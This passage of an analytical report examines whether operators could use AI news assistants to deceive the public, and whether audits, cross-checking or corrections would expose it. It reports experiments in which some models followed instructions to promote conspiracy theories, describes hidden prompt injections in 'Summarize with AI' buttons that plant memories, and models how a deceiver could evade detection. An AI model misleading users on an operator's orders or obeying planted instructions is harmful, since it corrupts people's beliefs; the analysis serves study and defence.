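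Not all models followed the instruction to mislead. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points and Grok 4 raised it by 20.9, but GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Such safeguards could hinder a customer or rogue employee who can only edit the system prompt, but they offer less protection against the company that owns the model, which could remove them through training, as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

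When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its ability to promote the theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points. This differs from the earlier finding that fabrication made a model no more persuasive, probably because the models were arguing for different kinds of conclusions. There are true facts on both sides of a policy such as a higher retirement age, so a persuader has little need to invent any, but true evidence for a false theory is scarce. Even so, in the first two experiments, belief rose by 11 or 12 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The chatbot could mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

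Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, participants had another conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Misled participants were also much less willing to spread what they had heard than one might expect. In the fourth experiment, arguments against a theory changed what people would post on social media far more than arguments for one.

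These results support the sceptics' view wherever an honest source can reach the same people. But in the experiments, the correction came immediately and addressed each false claim the person had just read. A user of a controlled assistant would have to come across a correction somewhere else, possibly weeks later. The experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction, because the researchers corrected everyone they had misled, for good ethical reasons.

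Conspiracy theories are also an imperfect stand-in for news, because the participants had already heard of them and began at around 55 on the scale.

### Television and the web under government control

Studies of government-controlled media cover millions of people and much longer periods. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas with and without the signal. Access to NTV was largely a matter of chance after accounting for measurable differences between the areas.

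Where people could watch NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government, the government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined vote was 6.3 points higher and turnout was 3.8 points lower. These effects are far larger than the one-point effect in the UBI experiment, but NTV was a whole television channel broadcasting during an election campaign, while the experiment used an occasional few sentences on one policy.

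In the Russian study, NTV could have changed votes by reporting facts that the state channels left out, by criticising the government, or both. The study can't separate these effects, and a channel that is independent of the government isn't necessarily neutral. Votes are also weak evidence of which facts people believed.

In the 2009 working-paper version, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya found that NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or used other sources of political news, and more effect on retired people, who watched much more television. A controlled source therefore seems to have the most power over people who depend on it. People who ask chatbots about the news mostly follow the news closely, so on this evidence they should be harder to mislead than the retired Russians were.

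The effect of leaving news out also depends on whether people would look for it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. The study included 1,400 students and ran from 2015 to 2017, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* A control group kept the usual censored internet. To encourage some of the students with access to read foreign news, the researchers also gave them quizzes that paid $2.50 each and required a visit to the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

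The encouragement led students to seek out politically sensitive information, which access alone didn't do, and its effect lasted. After the four months of quizzes ended, the encouraged students spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students who had only access, according to a summary of the paper by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves.

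Students who read the foreign news learned more about current events and changed their opinions. Lantern reports that the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 56th on a combined scale of all the outcomes, which is about 0.23 standard deviations if the scores follow a bell curve. Students also became more pessimistic about China's economic growth, a belief the researchers paid them to report honestly. But they passed little of this on to others. Chen and Yang calculated that, with so little demand and sharing, China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained free access.

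This is the closest field evidence on omission, and in one respect it supports the worry that a few assistants could control what people see. As with the omitted pension vote, an honest alternative doesn't protect people who have no reason to open it. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look."

The comparison is weaker for countries with a free press. Censorship in Beijing covered domestic news sites and social media as well, so the students were unlikely to come across a missing story by accident, whereas a British voter still could.

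Payment can bring people to a rival source in democracies too. Broockman and Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, and Fisher and colleagues cite the experiment as part of the evidence that biased outlets influence their audiences. Because the viewers were paid to switch, the experiment can show how a rival source affects those who use it, but not how many would have used it unpaid.

### Attitudes, facts and rival information

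The table sorts the results by what the researchers measured and by whether people could get rival information beforehand. The second distinction is rough, because participants in short experiments could remember earlier news and the Chinese control group still had some foreign contacts and domestic media.

| | Rival information available | Little or no rival information |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude or vote | UBI, eight covert weeks: 0.034 standard deviations (Velez and colleagues). One-sided search summary above balanced results: about 0.25 (Xu, Dash and colleagues). AI conversation after five to ten months: 1.9 points (Hackenburg and colleagues) | AI conversation, measured at once: 9.4 points on average (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025). Slanted history: 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations (Shu and colleagues). No independent national television: 8.9 points more for the government party (Enikolopov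 and colleagues) |
| Belief about a fact | Correction straight after a misleading conversation: belief 5.8 points below its starting level (Costello and colleagues). Encouragement to read uncensored news: more knowledge and a gloomier view of growth (Chen and Yang) | Misleading conversation, measured at once: belief up by 13.6 points in the first experiment (Costello and colleagues). Censored web: students knew less about current events (Chen and Yang) |

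The beliefs that matter most for mass deception are those about facts on which people have no other information. People then have no existing opinion or competing report that would lead them to doubt a lie. Most research on AI persuasion concerns attitudes, because political scientists want to know whether chatbots can change votes. The largest experiments, with tens of thousands of participants, are therefore only indirect evidence of whether an assistant could deceive people about the news.

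The two studies in that part of the table also don't test the central case, which is what users think happened after an assistant misreports a new event or leaves it out. Costello and his colleagues tested old, disputed theories in conversations that people agreed to have for a survey. Chen and Yang studied censorship of a country's web, with no assistants involved. Suzgun and colleagues tested assistants on news from the same day, but they only scored the answers. They did not have the assistants misreport or omit events, or ask readers what they believed afterwards.

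Most people would probably believe a plausible false report at first, but it is much less certain how long they would keep believing it. The strong effect of corrections suggests that users might stop believing the report as soon as they saw the television news. The effect of an omission might last longer, because a later report wouldn't contradict anything users remembered reading. Neither prediction has been tested directly.

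Researchers could run such an experiment with an assistant like the one Velez and colleagues built. They could choose a real but minor event, such as a vote on bus fares in another state, and have the assistant leave it out for half the users. They would pay all the users to ask about the week's news, then survey them some days later on whether the vote had taken place and how it went. If 50% of users knew the result when the assistant included the vote, the experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% when the assistant left it out. That is about 3,100 people in all, slightly fewer than took part in the UBI experiment. A second survey a month later could show how many had since learned the result elsewhere, and from which source.

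## Who compares assistants, and what one comparison can reveal

Corrections worked in the experiments by Costello and colleagues because the researchers gave one to every person they had misled. Users of a controlled assistant would get a correction only if somebody noticed that its answer was false. One way to notice is to ask another assistant the same question, which is easiest for people who already use more than one.

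### How many people use more than one assistant

Most Americans who use chatbot apps use only one. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% used one, 11% used two and 3% used three or more, according to Apptopia, which counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. Earlier in the year, *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) had reported that about 20% used at least two. That figure included apps people had opened only once, which probably explains most of the difference from Apptopia's 14%.

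The stricter count measures habit better, but it can miss people who check one assistant's answers against another's. Someone who opens Gemini twice a month, whenever ChatGPT gives a surprising answer, is comparing assistants but counts as a user of one app. The looser count would include that person, but also many people who tried a second app once and forgot about it.

Surveys give much higher figures. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 70% of AI users used ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement and 60% used Gemini. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 30% must have used both for that purpose, more than twice Apptopia's 14%. People may overstate their own use, and the survey could also count use through websites and assistants built into phones, which a count of apps can miss. Among Android users, 73% reported using Gemini,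 compared with 49% of iPhone users. PYMNTS attributes this gap mainly to Gemini being the default on Android phones.

People who use two assistants don't necessarily compare their answers. Blacker thinks people use several apps because they find some better for certain tasks. A lawyer who drafts contracts with Claude and asks ChatGPT about the news would never see the two disagree about the invented pension vote. Trying a second app also doesn't usually make people use the first one less. Apptopia followed four groups of users for 30 days before and after they downloaded a second chatbot app, and three of the groups spent more time with their original app after the download.

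There is little evidence on how many people deliberately cross-check news answers, and most of it concerns checks against non-AI sources. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), many respondents said they check AI search answers against non-AI sources, especially on health or politics. The Decoder reports that 44% of chatbot users who click through to a news source do so to verify facts. However, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click a media link at all. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey lists asking a chatbot whether a source is reliable as one use of chatbots for news, which 33% of users do, but it does not list asking a second chatbot the same question.

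Some of the checks people make on AI answers would not catch a false one. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (CJR, 2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes interviews that Northwestern University researchers held with 20 people who use AI for news. Participants scanned the citations for names such as CNN and took them as a sign that the answer was sound, often without opening the link. An operator could satisfy these readers by putting a trusted newspaper's name beside a false sentence.

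### Why a few people who check may be enough

A falsehood that reaches a very large audience can come to light even if almost nobody checks it. Suppose *n* people receive the same false answer, and each independently has a probability *p* of exposing it by noticing the falsehood and publishing enough evidence for others to investigate. The chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

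Nobody has measured *p*, but it could easily be tiny. If one recipient in 100 checked the answer, one in ten of those concluded it was more than a mistake, and one in 100 of those published the evidence, *p* would be 1 in 100,000.

| Chance that each recipient exposes the falsehood | 10,000 recipients | 100,000 recipients | 1,000,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
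| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The chance of exposure depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*, the average number of people who would expose the falsehood. When that number is three, the chance is already 95%. These people don't need a second assistant to notice the falsehood. A member of parliament who voted on the pension bill could spot a false result at once, as could anyone who had watched the debate.

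Comparison therefore protects people best against the largest deceptions. To convince most voters that the pension bill had passed, an operator would have to give the false answer to millions of people, some of whom would know it was false. If the operator wanted to mislead only 10,000 voters in one closely fought constituency, and *p* were 1 in 100,000, it would have about a 90% chance of escaping exposure. It could improve those odds by leaving out journalists and party workers, who are the most likely to check.

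Exposure also takes time. If a million people received the false answer at an even rate over ten days, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing it straight away, the chance of exposure would be 63% by the end of the first day and 95% by the end of the third. If the lie is told on the eve of an election, only people who receive it before the polls close can expose it in time.

### Omissions and ordinary mistakes

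The formula can badly overstate the chance of exposure when nobody thinks to check. Suppose an operator leaves an amendment out of every account of the pension bill, and there is an even chance that specialists are following that amendment. If they are, one recipient in 10,000 would expose the omission. If they aren't, nobody would. The average *p* is 1 in 20,000, so with a million recipients the formula gives a near certainty of exposure. The true chance is only 50%, because adding recipients doesn't help if none of them knows what is missing.

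Assistants also make ordinary mistakes, so they often disagree even when nobody has interfered. In Suzgun and colleagues' tests on same-day news, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer to 95.6% of the questions and GPT-5 to 85.0%. Exactly one of them was therefore right on between 11% and 19% of the questions, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. Someone who regularly compared them on details like these would get used to disagreement, and might take a deliberate falsehood for another ordinary error.

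A check can also fail because of how the question is worded. A person who has read a false report that the government won the pension vote may ask a second assistant *why* it won, which assumes the report is true. When Suzgun and colleagues put false details in their questions, the most easily misled model accepted them 64% of the time. An honest assistant could therefore confirm a dishonest one's story. Asking who won would be a much better check.

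### Answers that differ from one user to the next

Many assistants now store facts about their users and draw on them in later conversations, so two people can get different answers to the same question. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes research at MIT and Penn State that tested several models with 38 people, with and without this memory. Memory made the models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and to match their political outlook when explaining the news. But CJR notes that, as of April 2026, no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the way assistants present news and news sources.

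Users often don't know what an assistant has stored about them. Another study that CJR describes examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being explicitly asked. Josh Joseph, a scientist quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026), gives the example of someone who mentions money worries in passing. Weeks later, the chatbot steers that person towards better-paid jobs instead of more suitable ones, and the person has no way of knowing why.

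This makes it harder to interpret a difference between two answers. If a nurse and a retired miner compared their answers about the pension bill and found that only one mentioned the amendment, the company could say that it had tailored each answer to the reader. A journalist who tried to reproduce the nurse's answer from a new account might get an accurate one, leaving the nurse's screenshot as the only evidence.

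An operator could also give different falsehoods to different groups. Suppose it split a million users into 100 groups of 10,000 and gave each group its own false answer, and *p* was again 1 in 100,000. Someone would almost certainly expose at least one of the false answers, but on average about 90 of the 100 would go undetected. The first discovery would protect the other groups only if it led investigators to look for more.

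Outsiders can also tamper with an assistant's memory. CJR reports that in February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described companies that had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The instructions told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. If an assistant stored one, its user could get slanted answers that nobody else received, even though the assistant's maker had changed nothing.

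### What organised comparison catches

Groups that put the same questions to several assistants can find patterns that a single user can't. One of the largest such tests across several countries is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/EBU, 2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and comments wrongly added to a broadcaster's reporting. They did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to the German broadcaster DW, which took part.

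They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25%. Someone who used only Gemini might have blamed a bad link on chance, but comparing hundreds of answers from the four assistants showed that the fault was mostly Gemini's.

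The broadcasters also caught mistakes by comparing answers with facts they already knew. More than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that he was still pope, though Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Someone who compared two of these answers would have found that they agreed, so a second assistant is a poor check when both make the same mistake.

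Gemini also told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP received a very similar answer. A single user might have doubted their own memory, but the two newsrooms could compare answers and see that the error was not isolated.

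The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they compete with assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible, which most users don't do. Hiding the assistants' names helped keep reviewers from favoring one over another, but reviewers could still be strict with all four.

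Repeating a test shows whether assistants are changing. The BBC's share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in the larger study. The samples were small (362 and 237 answers), and the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first round. When the larger study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the same figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which suggests it had no newer ones.

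Audits with long gaps between them can miss short deceptions. If auditors collected answers for two weeks a year, they would have about a 4% chance of catching the day of a one-day lie. They would also need to ask about the right subject, which the broadcasters made a little more likely by adding questions about their own countries.

NewsGuard tests chatbots more often and concentrates on known falsehoods. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, it presents each false claim to the chatbots as three kinds of user might, including a propagandist. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time in NewsGuard's latest quarterly results. This method works for a claim that is already circulating, but if an operator invented a new one, NewsGuard would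 have to learn of it before testing for it.

Some failures don't appear when an audit asks each question in a new conversation. Jordaan describes a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism, which held simulated conversations with ten chatbots. The prompts moved from curiosity about extremist ideas towards approval of them, but the chatbots' safeguards did not become much stronger as the prompts became more extreme.

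To catch omissions, auditors need to start from the news instead of the answers. Bridgman and Owen did this with their 140 Canadian articles, so they could see how much of each story an assistant left out. Depending on the model, 54 to 81% of the answers covered enough of the original reporting that many readers would rarely need to open the article. The other 19 to 46% covered less, with no sign that anyone intended it, so a single deliberate omission would be hard to notice.

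### From exposure to correction

Exposing a falsehood corrects it only for the people who hear about the exposure and accept it. Suppose a million people read that the pension bill passed, and a newspaper then proves that the assistant misled them. If the story reached 40% of them and half of those believed it, only 200,000 people would learn the truth, even though the falsehood had been almost certain to be exposed. Exposure would still help people who hadn't yet asked, if the company restored the accurate answer.

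The company could dispute the finding by blaming the question, as Musk did when Grok posted antisemitic comments in July 2025. That excuse can be plausible, since the toolkit that BBC/EBU published with the study lists excessive sensitivity to prompt wording among the assistants' known failures. The company could easily explain away a single screenshot this way, but the same false answer to 22 newsrooms would be much harder to dismiss.

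Users may also dismiss a true report of an error. The people interviewed at Northwestern already knew that AI answers were imperfect and thought the convenience was worth it, so a headline about one more wrong answer might not seem important to them. Users could also place some of the blame on the news source instead of the assistant. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* cites BBC research in which 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

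People deceived by an assistant are harder to reach than people deceived by older media. A broadcaster can correct a false report in the next day's bulletin, which much of the same audience will watch. An assistant's users got their answers separately, and many have no reason to ask about the vote again. Those who hear of the newspaper's story may ask their usual assistant whether the newspaper is reliable, and a dishonest operator could have prepared its answer. Outsiders can only publish the correction widely and hope that the right people see it. The company may have records of who received the false answer and could notify them, but it would have little reason to if it had lied on purpose.

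## Whether separate assistants would give separate answers

Asking a second assistant is a useful check only if its answer could have differed from the first. Assistants can agree because a claim is true, because they share an error (as when three of them named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death), or because someone arranged for them to agree. A user who sees only the matching answers can't tell which of these is the reason.

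### How much a second answer adds

Suppose two assistants each wrongly answer 10% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pension bill passed. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the questions. If the second assistant repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 5%. If someone has arranged for the second to repeat every falsehood from the first, both are wrong on 10%, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal any of these errors.

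| How the errors are related | Both wrong | First assistant's errors that the second exposes | Matching answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Second repeats half of the first's errors | 5% | 50% | 5.6% |
| Second repeats all of them, as under coordination | 10% | None | 10% |

The last column is most useful to someone who has just received two matching answers. If the assistants' errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so about one matching pair in 82 is false. A user who asked only one assistant would get a false answer one time in ten.

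Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the assistants' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In the example, the chance that both assistants are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a 5% chance corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44. This chance can never exceed the lower of the two error rates, so a very accurate second assistant is a good check even if it shares many of the first one's weaknesses.

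When a question has more than two possible answers, two assistants can give different wrong answers, and a user who compared them would notice the disagreement. The user would be misled without warning only if both assistants gave the same wrong answer.

### Errors that models share

Correlated error is the tendency of different models to be wrong on the same questions and in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured it on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

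Wrong answers matched more often among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This may be because better models make fewer careless mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Comparing that pair's answers would almost never have exposed a mistake they both made.

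Later research found the same pattern on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. But a user who polled all 15 and followed the majority would have got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

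Adding more assistants also helps less than comparisons of pairs suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the maths problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs predicted. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On graduate-level science questions, every model failed on the same 12.7% when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, as they also do when people ask about the news.

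Multiple-choice tests can make models look more alike than they are, because two models that favour the same letter will often choose the same wrong option without sharing any false belief. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one small model answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Ali tested 24 models, most of them small, and moved the options to different letters. Apart from differences in general ability, the largest pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the letters rather than the content of the questions. This is a reason to be cautious about the 60%, but it doesn't provide an alternative estimate, because Ali was looking for groups of questions that models pass or fail together, which is slightly different from what Kim and colleagues measured.

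Assistants can also share errors because some questions are hard. Suppose that 90 of every 100 questions are about headlines, on which each assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and ten are about obscure amendments, on which each is wrong 82% of the time. Each assistant is then wrong on 10% of all questions. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 6.8% of all questions, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall. The second assistant would expose 98% of the first one's errors about headlines but only 18% of its errors about amendments. A single correlation for all questions can therefore hide that comparing assistants catches most errors about major news but few errors about details.

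Choosing assistants from different companies helps a little to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models with publicly available weights judge whether claims were true, and also read the models' judgements from their internal activity. On one version of the internal measure, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs, because that share also depends on each model's accuracy. On another version, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

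Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that the amount of structure two models' responses share is a better guide to the models' independence than who made them. They estimated this by measuring how well a compression program could shrink the two models' responses together, using responses from 38 models. Pairs with less in common gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated tests, though the relationship was modest. When five models voted, groups chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The differences between models are therefore useful, but they fall far short of making the models independent.

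Asking the same assistant again is a weak check on its answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to difficult science questions. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts in 77% of the cases, and in 48% of those cases its usual answer was wrong. Consistency shows that a model tends to give a particular answer, and an operator's instruction could also produce that tendency.

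Forecasting questions are closer to news questions than exam questions are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. However, an assistant can look up yesterday's vote but not the result of a future event, so the independence of two assistants' answers about news depends largely on what their searches find.

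### Different links to the same facts

Assistants agree about which news outlets to cite more than the outlets' popularity seems to explain. Carragher and Carley ranked each country's outlets by how often each AI system cited them and, separately, by how many visitors they had. The median correlation between a system's ranking and the traffic ranking was 0.51. If popularity were the only thing two systems had in common, the correlation between their rankings should be about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26, but it was 0.65.

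The difference could arise because the systems use some of the same search suppliers, are blocked by the same publishers or favour the same reliable newspapers. Only some of these would spread errors. The estimate of 0.26 may also be too low, because website traffic is an imperfect measure of popularity. For popularity alone to explain 0.65, each system's ranking would need a correlation of about 0.81 with the outlets' true popularity. That seems high, so something besides popularity probably also makes the systems' rankings similar.

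In Suzgun and colleagues' tests on BBC stories, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never did. Claude favoured the Indian outlet Aaj Tak for Hindi questions, and GPT-4o mini often cited Al Jazeera for Arabic ones. These differences may reflect which publishers each company can lawfully use as much as how well its search works.

Assistants that link to different sites can still depend on the same reporting. Claude got about 90% of the questions right without citing the BBC, so it must usually have found the same facts elsewhere. If another site had copied them from the BBC's article, an assistant that cited the BBC and one that cited the copy would both depend on one newsroom. Two answers about the pension vote are independent only if reporters established the result separately, for example if reporters from rival newspapers each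 watched the vote from the press gallery.

Two assistants can have similar general preferences among a country's outlets, as the correlation of 0.65 suggests, and still open different articles for the same question. Carragher and Carley conclude that consulting several systems gives a reader meaningfully more diversity than consulting one. This helps when one outlet has made a mistake, but not when all the outlets have repeated the same misleading press release.

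Shared errors can also come from retrieval, which caused more than 70% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues recorded. On Hindi questions, similar wrong answers recurred in models from all four companies, which the researchers attribute to a common weakness in multilingual search. The models cited English Wikipedia more than any other site on those questions, including every Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear, so users in India might see fewer of them.

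A question that takes a false report for granted can also mislead both assistants. Suzgun and colleagues put 100 such questions to each of four models. Gemini 3 Pro failed to challenge the false detail 20% of the time, Claude 22%, Grok 41% and GPT-5 64%. If Gemini's and GPT-5's failures were independent, both would fail on the same question about 13% of the time. They could both fail at most 20% of the time, which is Gemini's own rate.

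An assistant can flag a false detail in a question and still give the wrong answer. Claude flagged 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Grok flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly, because its search often found accurate information even when it hadn't flagged the false detail. For someone comparing assistants, a warning from one of them is useful even if its own answer is wrong, because it gives them a reason to check the question.

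Several assistants can also leave out the same information without any arrangement. Peter and colleagues developed a way to detect this by comparing models before and after post-training, the training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. They asked models from eight families for solutions to climate change, using 64 versions of the question 50 times each, then sorted the answers into 48 topics. If post-training makes a topic rarer in most families, a user who compares assistants may not notice its absence, because few of them mention it. Peter and colleagues found that models trained for a particular subject can help preserve a wider range of topics.

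### When only one company lies

Correlated error weakens comparison much less when only one company is lying. A rival assistant may have similar training and read similar pages, but it doesn't receive the dishonest company's instructions. If OpenAI had ChatGPT falsely report that the pension bill passed, Gemini would still find honest newspaper reports of the defeat. It would confirm the lie about as often as it ordinarily gets that question wrong. In the earlier example, that error rate was 2% for a headline and 82% for an obscure amendment.

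This protection could fail in two ways. The second assistant might run on the same company's model under another name, so a falsehood trained into the model would appear in both. Or websites might repeat the false answer, and the second assistant might find it there. If the answer was about a major vote, those copies would compete with many accurate reports.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to check an assistant's answers without knowing the truth. A user could ask in separate conversations whether a bill passed and whether it failed. If the assistant says yes to both, it must be wrong about one. In their tests, after correcting for models' tendency to say yes, these contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. The check would rarely catch a competent lie, since an operator who wanted people to believe the bill had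 passed would have the assistant answer both questions consistently.

A deceiver who expects users to compare assistants has to make several of them give the same answer, by controlling either the companies that run them or something they all depend on.

### The price of silencing every outlet

Economists studied a similar problem long before chatbots. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a government that wants to hide bad news about itself in a country where the press is legally free. The government can pay news outlets to keep quiet, and each outlet weighs the payment against what it would earn by publishing.

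In the model, *n* outlets all have the same damaging story. The audience for it is worth *a* in total, shared equally among the outlets that publish. If all the other outlets have accepted bribes, the remaining one could publish alone and earn the whole of *a*, so it will refuse any bribe worth less. The same is true of every outlet, so the government must offer each one a bribe worth at least *a*.

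Bribes can also be costly to deliver. Besley and Prat use τ for the amount the government must spend to give an outlet one unit of benefit. It must therefore spend τ*a* on each outlet and *n*τ*a* in total. If staying in power is worth *r* to the government, it can silence the press only when

*n*τ*a* ≤ *r*.

For example, suppose five outlets could earn £10 million between them from the story, and bribes cost nothing extra to deliver. The government would have to pay each outlet £10 million, or £50 million in all, even though each would earn only £2 million if all five published. With ten outlets, the total would be £100 million for the same audience. In this model, having more independent companies protects the public even if they all offer much the same news.

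Besley and Prat count favourable regulation, as well as cash, as a payment, and they expect a news outlet to be easier to influence if its owner has other businesses that could benefit. An AI company that wanted government contracts or a favourable competition ruling would be in a similar position. Besley and Prat also expect foreign-owned media to be more independent, so a government might find an assistant from another country the hardest to silence.

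The model assumes that outlets can hide news but not invent it, and that one truthful outlet is enough to inform every voter. The second assumption fits assistants poorly, because most regular users of chatbot apps use only one. The assumption also affects how much a government would have to pay for silence. Suppose five assistants earn £2 million each, and users would hardly notice if all five left out the story. If one reported it and a fifth of its rivals' customers switched to it, it would gain £1.6 million. The government could then silence all five for £8 million instead of £50 million.

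Companies might demand more than this to cover the risk of exposure. Customers who would ignore one missing story might leave if they learned the company had taken money to hide it, and its managers could face prosecution. The £8 million is therefore closer to a minimum, but it shows that the protection in Besley and Prat's model depends on people finding the honest outlet.

### How Peru's government bought television

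Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed politicians, judges and the media for their silence and cooperation, and kept receipts and videotapes of the deals. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out what each kind of cooperation cost between 1998 and 2000.

Montesinos spent the most on television. He paid the channels more than $3 million a month in total, compared with less than $300,000 for the politicians he needed for a majority in Congress and roughly $250,000 for judges. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, got $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 got $500,000 and in return let him review each day's news before broadcast. Its contract also barred it from mentioning election candidates without his written approval.

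Montesinos bribed all five private broadcasters and a cable service, some of them with business deals and favours from judges. He did not bribe Channel N, a cable channel that most Peruvians couldn't afford and that had only tens of thousands of viewers. In Besley and Prat's model, one honest channel would have informed every voter, and the other bribes would have been wasted. But so few people watched Channel N that Montesinos could ignore it. Fujimori won another term in May 2000, in an election that many people thought was rigged.

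The government fell about three and a half months later, after a television broadcast showed Montesinos paying an opposition politician $15,000 a month to change sides. Montesinos had made the tape himself, because he recorded the meetings so that he could threaten anyone who turned against him.

A similar arrangement among AI companies would need fewer accomplices, but whoever ran it would still have to check that each company obeyed and keep the story consistent. Montesinos met television executives every day to plan the evening news. If five assistants falsely reported that a pension bill had passed, users would ask about the margin, which legislators had voted against their party, and what happened next, and the invented details would have to match. An omission would be easier to coordinate because it would not require invented details.

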